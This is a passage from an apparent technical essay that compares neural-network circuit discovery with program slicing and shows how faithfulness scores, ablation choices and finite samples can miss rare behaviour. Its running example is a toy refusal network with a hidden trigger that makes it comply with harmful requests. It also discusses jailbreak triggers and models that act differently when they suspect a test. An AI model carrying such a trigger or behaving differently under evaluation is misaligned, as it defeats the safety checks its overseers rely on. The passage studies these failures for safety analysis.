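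The second application was pruning a classifier that needs to recognise only some of its original classes. Accuracy on those classes was still around 80% after 55% of the weights were removed, without retraining. The third was protecting a model against theft. When the researchers hid the half of the parameters that NNSlicer ranked as most important for certain classes, an attacker who retrained the rest on up to 50,000 images got less than 10% accuracy on those classes.

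None of these uses requires the slice to behave exactly as the network does. A pruned classifier with 80% accuracy may be good enough for its job, but it would be a very poor slice by Weiser's definition. Zhang and colleagues state that their slices are defined for a set of inputs, and they leave static and conditioned slicing to future work. They suggest that conditioned slices might help developers understand the conditions, such as lighting or viewpoint, under which a network is more vulnerable.

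Later slicing tools still relied on a dataset. In *NeuSemSlice*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first ranked the neurons of an image classifier by their contribution over the whole dataset, but found the ranking unreliable. By one measure, switching off the neurons between the top 20% and 30% did more damage than switching off those between the top 10% and 20%. They therefore ranked neurons separately for each image category, merged the results, and used them to compress and retrain networks. For language models, most work of this kind has been called circuit discovery.

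### Deleting edges and checking the score

*ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) introduced observation-based slicing, the kind of slicing most like circuit discovery. The slicer deletes a line, reruns the program on chosen tests, and keeps the deletion if the observed values stay the same. It doesn't trace dependences or rely on the rules of a particular programming language, so it can handle systems that mix several languages.

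Suppose we slice the permission program this way, using tests in modes 0 and 3 and observing what line 7 prints. The tool starts from the end of the program, because a line that sets a variable usually comes before the lines that use it.

- Deleting line 7 removes the output, so line 7 stays. Line 6 prints only `log`, so it goes.
- Line 5 can't go by itself if the language rejects an `if` with nothing under it, so the tool tries deleting lines 4 and 5 together. Neither test uses mode 7, so the output doesn't change and both lines go.
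- Line 3 goes as well. Deleting line 2 would leave `allow` without a value, so it stays.
- Line 1 goes because nothing uses the request or the mode any more.

The result is the same two-line slice as before. If we add a test in mode 7, we have to keep lines 1, 4 and 5, and the result is the full static slice. But we can't tell from the procedure when we have enough tests. If the program also granted permission in mode 12, slicing with either set of tests would remove that branch.

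ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, follows nearly the same steps as observation-based slicing. Binkley and colleagues proposed observation-based slicing for ordinary programs, so this comparison goes beyond their proposal.

| | Observation-based slicing | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Order | last line to first | output to input |
| Trial | delete a line and rerun the program | overwrite what one edge carries and rerun the model |
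| Inputs | chosen tests | chosen prompts |
| Keep the deletion if | the observed values are identical on every test | the average KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ |

The last row shows that the circuit has the weaker guarantee. An observation-based slice matches the program exactly on the tests, whereas each of ACDC's deletions may increase the divergence by almost τ. After n deletions, the threshold guarantees only that the total increase is below nτ. With 32,000 deletions and τ = 0.001, that limit is 32, which is far too loose to be useful, so someone has to score the finished circuit separately. Edge attribution patching also depends on the chosen prompts.

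If we remove lines 4 and 5 from the permission program, the resulting program never grants permission, so it is safe. With tests in modes 0 and 3, observation-based slicing reduces both programs to the same two lines. Someone who has only those two lines can't tell which program they came from, so they can't conclude that it is safe. Similarly, the two-unit refusal network and a safe network without unit v would give the same circuit if no prompt contained the trigger.

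The search therefore gives evidence only about the prompts it used. Researchers normally test the circuit on other prompts too. If these are a random sample from the same source, a good score supports a statistical claim about prompts from that source, but it is not evidence about kinds of prompts the source never produces.

Program slicing has a similar limit. In *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* (2015), Binkley and several of the same colleagues explain that one can compute only an under-approximation of the true observation-based slice, so the computed slice may lack statements that matter. Binkley and Moonen point out in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (2022) that the environment in which the program runs can also affect the slice.

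### Circuits for a single prompt

The query circuit in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) is the closest to a one-input dynamic slice. It explains a model's answer to one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, query circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on average. A strict dynamic slice would have to match the model completely on its one input.

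With only one prompt, even scoring the circuit becomes difficult. Wu and Barez measure performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. On one question about marketing, the model scored −0.04, so it slightly disfavoured the correct option, while the circuit scored 0.10. The corrupted prompt gave −0.16. The usual normalised score came out at 2.15, which is hard to interpret because the two disagreed about the answer. Wu and Barez therefore use

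$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(M)-m(C)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}\right|,\,1\right),$$

where m is performance on that single question. This score treats a circuit that does too well the same as one that does too badly, and here it gives 0.

Wu and Barez found that a circuit for one prompt is harder to find than a circuit for a whole task, even though it only has to match the model on that prompt. On IOI, 1,000 edges recovered about 65% of GPT-2 small's performance when the search used the whole dataset, but less than 50% on average when it used one prompt at a time. They attribute this partly to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces, and partly to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how they combine.

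They also noticed that when the search failed on a prompt, searching on a paraphrase could find a small circuit that worked for the original. They built their method on this observation, which also suggests that a circuit can be correct for prompts that weren't used to find it.

### Whether a mechanism carries over to new prompts

A defender of circuits could argue that a circuit applies beyond the dataset used to find it. Nobody writes a network line by line, and it uses the same weights for every prompt, so training should often favour a general method over thousands of special cases. A circuit that captures this method should work on untried prompts, much as someone who knows that a calculator carries the one can predict its answers to new sums. On this view, the dataset is only a means of finding the mechanism, and we are justified in relying on the circuit wherever the network uses that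 mechanism.

If this is right, a program slice is a misleading comparison, because programmers do write special cases. Gao and colleagues used one of their circuits to make successful predictions about long lists, which also supports this view. But the argument assumes that the model has one mechanism for the task and that the search found it. A high score on the original prompts doesn't establish either. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, therefore tests generalisation to a related task separately from faithfulness.

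Rai and colleagues tested the idea by writing 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to search for a circuit and kept 200 others for testing. They then paired variants and tested each one's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than chance would explain. Both circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, so a difference in size can't account for the failures.

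| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, which come from three models, only 43 transferred in both directions. The success rate is higher when each direction is counted separately, with transfer succeeding in 172 of 272 cases. Both totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. On sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names, every circuit transferred. So some circuits generalise, but a good score on one variant is not enough to show which ones will.

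The entity-binding failures are striking because the variants are so similar. Each prompt lists eight objects and the boxes they are in ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and so on), and the model must say what is in one of the boxes. In one set of variants, only the position of the relevant box in the list changes. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.93 when the question was about the first box and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The circuits for these two positions shared 41% of their combined edges, compared with 60–76% for neighbouring positions.

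Transfer in only one direction may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two mechanisms partly overlap. The model may also have a single mechanism, with each search finding a different part of it. The explanation makes little difference to whether the circuit can replace the model, because the circuit fails on the new prompts in all three cases.

A circuit can also appear to transfer to another task only because the two tasks share many output tokens. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations and found a circuit for each. They tested the circuit for copying a string on swapping the string's first and last characters. It scored 0.64 over the whole output, where 1 is a perfect match with the model. But most of the output is the same for both tasks, and the circuit scored 0.01 on the tokens where the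 correct answers differed.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also tested whether a high score shows that a circuit contains only one mechanism. They mixed equal numbers of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
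| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for arithmetic. The circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. It appears to combine two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its scores. A researcher who had thought of the prompts as a single task might have described the circuit as the mechanism for that task.

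To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before searching for a circuit in each group. Their version groups prompts for which similar edges seem to matter. When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. On the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. For these tests, the researchers set the number of groups in advance to match the number of variants. On the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

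Sorting prompts into groups this way could bring circuits closer to conditioned slices, with group membership as the condition. But Rai and colleagues leave open how to decide which group a new prompt belongs to, and some groups may have no human-understandable description. They also warn that averaging over a dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that few of the prompts use.

### Why joining circuits can fail

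If one circuit covers too few prompts, one possible fix is to find several and join them. The circuit from the mixture of two tasks looks almost like a union of the two single-task circuits, and it works on both tasks. Similarly, Beszédes and colleagues proposed the union slice, which combines a program's dynamic slices for many test cases into one.

However, a union of correct slices can be incorrect. *Unions of Slices are not Slices* (De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, 2003) gives a seven-line example. The version below changes the variables and values to fit the permission program and adds a line to print the result.

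```
1  read(mode)
2  allow = 1
3  guard = 1
4  if mode == 7 then
5      guard = 0
6  if guard == 1 then
7      allow = 0
8  print(allow)
```

The guard normally sets permission to 0, but mode 7 switches the guard off, so the program prints 1 in mode 7 and 0 otherwise. In mode 7 the printed value comes from line 2, so the correct dynamic slice for that input is lines 2 and 8. In mode 0 the value comes from line 7, which runs because of lines 3 and 6, so the correct dynamic slice for that input is lines 3, 6, 7 and 8.

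The union consists of lines 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. It prints 0 in every mode, including mode 7, which one of the two original slices got right. The union fails in mode 7 because it lacks line 5, which switches off the guard. Neither slice includes line 5, because it doesn't run in mode 0, and in mode 7 its only effect is to stop line 7 from running, so it isn't among the steps that produced the value 1.

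Even static slices can fail in this way if they meet only Weiser's definition. De Lucia and colleagues describe a program that sets x to 2, adds 1, copies x to y, then sets x to 2 again, adds 1 and copies x to z. A correct slice for z can use the first line that sets x to 2 instead of the second. Joining it with a slice for y makes the program add 1 twice, so z ends up as 4 instead of 3. Static slices from a dependence graph avoid this problem because each one contains everything its statements depend on, which isn't true of circuits found by searching on a dataset.

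Mondorf and colleagues tested unions of circuits. The circuit for reversing a string got 96% of reversals right, and the circuit for swapping the first and last characters got 27% of them right. Their union got 45%, so adding components to a good circuit made it much worse at reversing strings. Joining circuits can also create an ability. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last character, but their union could 78% of the time. This was a small model trained on artificial data, but the results show that one can't infer a union's behavior from that of its parts. A developer who joined a circuit for ordinary refusals to circuits for several known jailbreaks would have to test the union again on all the prompts that the separate circuits covered.

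For programs, one solution is to compute a single slice that is correct for every chosen input. De Lucia and colleagues credit this method to Hall, who had already noticed the problem with dynamic slices. The search on mixed prompts is closer to Hall's method than to a union, because it scored every edge on both tasks before choosing any. That may be why its circuit did well on both. But Hall's slices may still be wrong for inputs that were not chosen.

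### Prompts that nobody tested

A safety case, the argument a developer gives for why a model is safe enough to use, usually has to cover prompts that nobody has tested. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger that makes the model comply with a harmful request. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. A circuit could match the model on every sampled prompt and still lack the components that respond to the trigger. Attackers also search for such prompts, so the trigger may turn up more often in use than in a random sample.

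Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a circuit found using test prompts may describe only that behaviour. Components that matter only in real conversations could make no difference in any run of the search, which would then remove them just as the slicer removed lines 4 and 5. The circuit would be like a conditioned slice whose condition is that the prompt looks like a test. Searching with prompts from real conversations would reduce this problem but would still miss a trigger that no user had typed yet.

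## How replacement values change the circuit being tested

A circuit's output on a prompt also depends on the values the researcher substitutes for the complement, so testing more prompts doesn't settle what the circuit does on any one of them. In program slicing, replacing the values that deleted statements computed doesn't change the slice's output, as long as the slice is closed under dependence. In the permission program, for example, no line in the slice for `allow` reads `log`, so the slice would print the same value of `allow` whether we set `log` to 0, its average or a million.

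Circuits are rarely closed in this way, so overwriting the complement changes their inputs. For example, the refusal network with two hidden units refuses when $u-2v$ is above 0. The circuit keeps u, so the tester has to choose a value for v, and that choice can change whether the network refuses.

| Request | Full model | Circuit, v = 0 | Circuit, v = 0.25 (average over all four inputs) | Circuit, v = 1 (from a harmful request with the trigger) |
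|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with or without trigger | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| Harmful, no trigger | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Harmful, trigger | answers | refuses | refuses | answers |

The circuit contains the same unit in every column. Its one error is a false reassurance on the request with the trigger when v is set to 0 or 0.25, and a false alarm on the request without the trigger when v is set to 1. The average of v also depends on which inputs are included. Over the two harmful inputs alone, it is 0.5, which makes $u-2v$ equal to 0 on a harmful request, so the circuit answers everything.

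### Six choices behind one score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation, one of which is the replacement value.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features |
| What to overwrite | a component's whole output, one connection between two components, or one complete path from input to output |
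| Replacement value | zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or random noise |
| Positions in the text | all of them, or only some |
| Direction | run an ordinary prompt and damage it, or run a corrupted prompt and repair it |
| Target | the circuit or the complement |

They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A researcher can test whether a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour by running an ordinary prompt and overwriting the complement with corrupted activations, or by running a corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's activations from an ordinary run. Researchers would call both results faithfulness, so the difference is easy to overlook. In the second test, information from the ordinary prompt can flow from the restored components to the output through connections outside the circuit, which the first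 test blocks.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the logit difference was recovered. Wang and colleagues had overwritten the outputs of whole heads with averages, and had left each of the circuit's heads running only at the positions in the sentence where the circuit uses it. Changing these details moved the score a long way:

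- Overwriting single connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, although for single connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ignoring positions, so that a component counts as in the circuit everywhere or nowhere, lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of prompts raised it steadily.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The published circuit specifies both connections and positions, so the most suitable test uses both. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit much less if they had seen these other scores, and might have included different connections.

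The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging last.

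The percentages for single prompts also varied widely. For the middle half of the prompts, they could differ by up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can easily occur when the full model barely prefers one name over the other. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit "recovers" 10,000%. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

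A replacement can also add information. In another test, Miller and colleagues used a language model called Pythia-2.8B to predict which of three sports a named athlete plays. When they overwrote the entire model with average activations, it was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations carried information about the other athlete's sport. A refusal circuit could be affected in the same way. The complement may push towards answering if the replacement values come from harmless requests, and towards refusing if they come from harmful ones.

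### When the ablation sets the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether a single correct circuit lies behind these scores, with some ablations just better at finding it. They used Tracr, which compiles short programs into small transformers, so the correct mechanism is known in advance. One such program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x.

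The compiled network has a connection from the input to an attention head that serves only to give the head the position of each letter. Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the activation with one from another string doesn't affect the calculation, and a search that uses such replacements would drop the connection. Setting the activation to zero erases the positions and breaks the calculation, so a search that uses zeros has to keep the connection.

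Conmy and colleagues had used this network to compare three search methods. They scored the methods against the circuit for zero ablation but ran them with replacement activations from other prompts, and no method recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit for that kind of ablation instead, and adapted two of them to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

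Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". For indirect objects, they recommend using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and averages if it should include only the mechanism that picks the right name, given that a name comes next. They don't compare this with program slicing, but the ablation serves partly as a slicing criterion, since it helps determine which behaviour the smaller system has to preserve and the researcher has to choose it before the search begins.

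With the wrong replacement values, a circuit can match the full model on a test of a safety property without containing any of the units that compute that property. Suppose someone looks for a refusal circuit using only harmful requests without the trigger, and sets ablated activations to their averages over those requests. In the two-unit network, u then averages 1 and v averages 0. A circuit that contains neither unit still has a refusal score of 1, so it refuses every request in the collection, as the full model does. It would also refuse harmless requests, because its score comes entirely from the replacement values and it has no means of detecting harm.

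### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

A score that changes with the ablation could still be useful if the better of two circuits reliably scored higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit might score higher just by containing more of the model.

For each circuit, they measured two things on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first was an ordinary faithfulness score, based on the KL divergence from the full model. The second was agreement, the percentage of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, mistakes included. For the task of completing a span of years, they counted any later year as correct. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score had the lower agreement.

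Researchers started with circuits that others had published and made altered copies by removing some components and adding the same number from outside the circuit. They used no search algorithm, so any wrong ranking had to come from the scoring. They tested four tasks on pretrained language models, including ones involving indirect objects and year spans, and ten tasks on small networks built around a known mechanism. When the replacement values for ablated activations came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks.

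Other replacement values often did much worse. On the year-span task, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the score used zeros. A coin toss would misrank at most half of the pairs, so the score was useless for choosing a circuit here. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick. But on the indirect-object task, zeros did better than averages, misranking 19.5% of such pairs compared with 24.7%.

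Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method found. Three of the methods were edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and ACDC. The fourth, Edge-SP, is a form of subnetwork probing. These are the percentages of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks:

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
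| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The errors in the first column are less serious than they look, because the misranked circuits were only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average and the researchers counted any difference, however small. They ran each of the 100 prompts with three different sets of replacement values, so one percentage point on the yardstick is three runs out of 300. A new sample of prompts might well reverse the order of many of these pairs. Some errors in the other columns are more serious. With zeros as the replacement values, the misranked Edge-SP circuits were 11.75 percentage points worse on average.

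Switching to another faithfulness score didn't help much. With replacement values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs of discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logits and 17.6% for one based on probabilities.

### What the yardstick can show

The standard used to judge the faithfulness scores also depends on an ablation. To find out how a circuit answers, Geng and colleagues always replaced the complement with activations from other prompts, whatever the faithfulness score had used. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that scores based on zeros and scores based on activations from other prompts rank the circuits very differently, but not which ranking is right. If the standard had used zeros, some of the same disagreements would have counted against the scores based on activations from other prompts.

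Some evidence suggests that the metric measures something real. The published circuit for indirect objects gave the model's answer on 99% of new prompts. Copies with one component exchanged averaged almost the same, and copies with three quarters of their components exchanged averaged 48%. The published circuit for another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, scored only 34%. That could mean that the circuit is poor, but the low score may also be partly due to the metric, since Miller and colleagues had found that this circuit does much better when the test overwrites single connections with averages rather than with values from other prompts.

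The first column of the table avoids this problem, because the score and the yardstick both use values from other prompts. They still use different prompts, and the score compares the whole distribution of predictions while the yardstick compares only the answer. A small change in probability can flip a close answer, while a large change elsewhere may not change the answer. These results therefore show that a circuit can be closer to the model in its probabilities and further from it in its answers. The answers matter more for a harm predicate, because it is applied to the response.

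Any measure of a circuit requires some ablation, because the circuit can't produce output until something replaces the complement (the rest of the network). A claim that a circuit refuses all harmful requests is therefore incomplete unless it includes what replaced the complement. Geng and colleagues also note that a circuit could match the model on their measure without using the same mechanism.

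They think the wrong rankings come from context distortion, their term for a circuit's components receiving inputs they would not get in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the difference was at least half a percentage point and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. They kept the circuits unchanged but restored some of the overwritten connections to their values in the full model on the same prompt. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones.

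A small change was often enough. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups of connections worked, where a group is all the overwritten connections into one component. The typical repair in those pairs involved one component and 17 connections.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the circuits' surroundings as well as on the circuits themselves. It is weaker evidence that the intact values corrected a distortion, because each pair had up to 50 attempts, ten at each of five sizes, and needed only one success. Even if restoring connections only shuffled the ranking at random, some attempts would have put the better circuit first. Restored values can also carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues point this out and therefore offer the method as a diagnosis, not as a new score. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without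 distorting its inputs.

### Replacing activations with equivalent ones

One remedy is to replace activations only with values that should make no difference if the explanation of the circuit is correct. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes this approach. The researcher first writes down what each important component is supposed to represent. The test then works backwards from the output, replacing each important component's activation with one from another input on which the component should represent the same thing. It replaces activations that are unimportant according to the explanation with ones from randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

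Suppose a component is meant to check whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so the component's activation on one should work just as well on the other. An ordinary circuit test doesn't replace the activations of the circuit's own components, so it doesn't test what they represent.

Redwood Research also explains why it uses activations from other inputs. If we believed that the model never uses a component's output, we could replace that output with huge numbers, but in a neural network this would usually wreck the model. Researchers normally want to test the weaker claim that the output's variation from one input to the next carries nothing relevant to the task. An activation from a random input stays within the usual range of values but doesn't depend on the present input. For a program slice, the stronger claim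 that the output is never used is true, which is why `log` could be a million.

Causal scrubbing can still approve a false explanation. Take 100 harmful requests, ten of them with the trigger, and suppose someone explains the two-unit network by saying that u detects harm and v doesn't matter. The full model refuses the 90 requests without the trigger. In the test, u always comes from another harmful request, so it stays at 1. But v comes from a request chosen at random, so it has a 10% chance of being 1, in which case the network answers. Each request therefore has a 90% chance of being refused, and the expected refusal rate matches the full model's.

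The explanation passes even though it leaves out the unit that causes every harmful answer. The scrubbed network refuses most requests with the trigger and answers some without it, and these errors cancel in the average. Comparing the scrubbed network with the full model on each request would reveal the problem, because they would agree only 82% of the time. As with interchange tests, neither the average nor the per-request comparison would reveal the omission if no request included the trigger.

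The method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues say this often makes it intractable. It also requires an explanation of every important component, which an automatic search doesn't supply. Later researchers dropped that requirement and tested only whether each path matters, which brings the method close to the ordinary circuit test.

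### Removing parts in any combination

Most circuit tests overwrite the whole complement at once, which can hide components whose effects cancel out. Suppose one component of the complement adds 3 to the refusal score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the score by 3. A search that can choose among thousands of components has many opportunities to remove a combination whose effects cancel. This may partly explain why Drori's pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task.

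Researchers have tried to solve this problem with parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains why it isn't enough to check that the important parts work alone. Someone could invent a set of networks that are each good at one of the model's tasks but have nothing to do with how the model performs it. They could then add one more part, equal to the model's weights minus all of theirs, so that the parts add up exactly to the model. A single part would reproduce the model's output on each task, so the parts would pass the check without explaining how the model works.

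The paper therefore sets a stricter condition. The output should stay the same when someone removes the unimportant parts in any combination, completely or partway. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), writes this with a multiplier for each part c of the weights,

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c .$$

Here $g_c$ is the part's estimated importance on the current input, from 0 to 1, and $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The multiplier is always 1 for a fully important part, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 for a completely unimportant part, and the output should hardly change whichever value is used. Nobody has to choose a replacement activation from another prompt, although a multiplier of 0 still sets the part's contribution to zero.

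Nobody can check every combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey choose each $r_c$ at random during training. Training this way correctly recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks. But random choices can miss the worst case. Suppose the complement has 100 components, 50 that each add 0.1 to the refusal score and 50 that each subtract 0.1. If we toss a coin to decide whether to keep or remove each one, the score typically changes by about 0.5, whereas removing only the 50 that add to it lowers it by 5.

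Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging multipliers. They had found that training without one produced parts that looked unimportant when removed at random, but that an adversary could remove in ways that made the model's predictions worse than random. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and divided its weights into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text.

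The result held against a weak adversary but not a strong one. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the two models' predictions had almost nothing in common. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore completely change what the model does. The model lost accuracy even without an adversary. Using only the parts with any importance at all, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

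Bushnaq and colleagues say it would be trivial to raise that last figure to an almost perfect match by training for a match with only the important parts running, but that such a score is easy to cheat. Most circuit searches based on adjustable masks do train for this kind of match. Bushnaq and colleagues think the resulting circuits are very unlikely to withstand an adversary, though they did not test any.

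### How strong the adversary should be

An unlimited adversary would reject good explanations as well as bad ones. A network can contain many mechanisms that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise to the output. The noise normally cancels out, like the 100 small effects above. An adversary that removes only the mechanisms whose noise is positive can build up a large effect from parts the model is hardly using. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same multipliers for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on one input. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking for robustness to the removals that someone might realistically make.

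That suits a person who wants to edit the model. Someone making a safety argument about the unedited model won't remove anything from it, so they need to know whether the complement could change the verdict on some prompt in D. A circuit that omits two components still gives the right verdicts if those components cancel on every prompt in D, but it may not if they cancel only on the prompts used in the search. We can use a failed adversarial test to find which components to examine, but not to determine which of these is the case.

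The test result also depends on the kind of adversary, as the two-unit network shows. Suppose we have no prompt with the trigger, and we test the circuit {u} on a harmful request, where v is 0. An adversary that scales down v's input weights but leaves the constant −1 alone can't raise v above 0 on this request, so the circuit passes. An adversary that takes v from other prompts in the collection finds only zeros, so the circuit passes again. An adversary that can set v to any number from 0 to 1 will find that the circuit answers the request whenever v is 0.5 or more, and so identifies v as a danger without seeing the trigger.

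That freedom also leads to more false alarms. If a filter removed the trigger from every request before it reached the model, v would never be 1 on a real input, so the adversary's finding would be a false alarm. Identifying such cases requires working out which values the complement can take on real inputs. The adversary could also miss a harmful value, so ruling out the whole range requires a proof.

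## Why a high average score can hide harmful disagreements

A safety property covers every prompt in D, whereas a faithfulness score is normally an average over a sample of prompts. The average can be excellent even if the circuit is badly wrong on a few prompts, and those may be the only prompts on which the model does harm. Geng and colleagues found 333 pairs of equal-sized language-model circuits in which the circuit with the better average divergence matched the model's answer less often on new prompts, by at least 5 percentage points.

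Some recent methods still accept a circuit based only on its average score. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an automatic check accepts a circuit if its average KL divergence from the full model is at most a fifth of the divergence when everything is ablated. If ablating everything gives a divergence of 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the check accepts any circuit with an average of up to 0.2 nats. Even an average much smaller than 0.2 nats leaves room for a serious disagreement about harm between the circuit and the full model.

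### Rare harm and the KL divergence

Suppose that the model responds harmfully to a certain prompt once in 1,000 runs, and the circuit once in a million. If we record only whether each response is harmful, the divergence is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx 0.0069-0.0010=0.0059\text{ nats}.$$

The circuit understates the rate of harm by a factor of 1,000, yet the divergence is only 0.0059 nats, less than a thirtieth of 0.2 nats. If the circuit matches the model in every other respect, this is also the divergence between their complete responses. Even if the circuit were harmful only once in a trillion runs, the divergence would be just 0.02 nats, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two harm rates.

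False alarms affect the divergence even less. If we swap the two rates, so that the circuit is harmful once in 1,000 runs and the model once in a million, the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose someone compares verdicts instead of averages. They draw 1,000 prompts at random from D, and the circuit and the model get the same verdict on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. They can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

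If a test on n prompts finds no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n. After 100 such prompts, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million prompts. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a billion queries resembled the prompts in D, a disagreement rate of 0.3%, the limit for 1,000 prompts, would produce three million disagreements.

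### Small differences add up over a response

KL divergence has a chain rule that connects scores for single tokens to the whole response that the harm predicate judges. For a response of T tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(y_{1:T}\mid x)\,\|\,C(y_{1:T}\mid x)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim M}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,C(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

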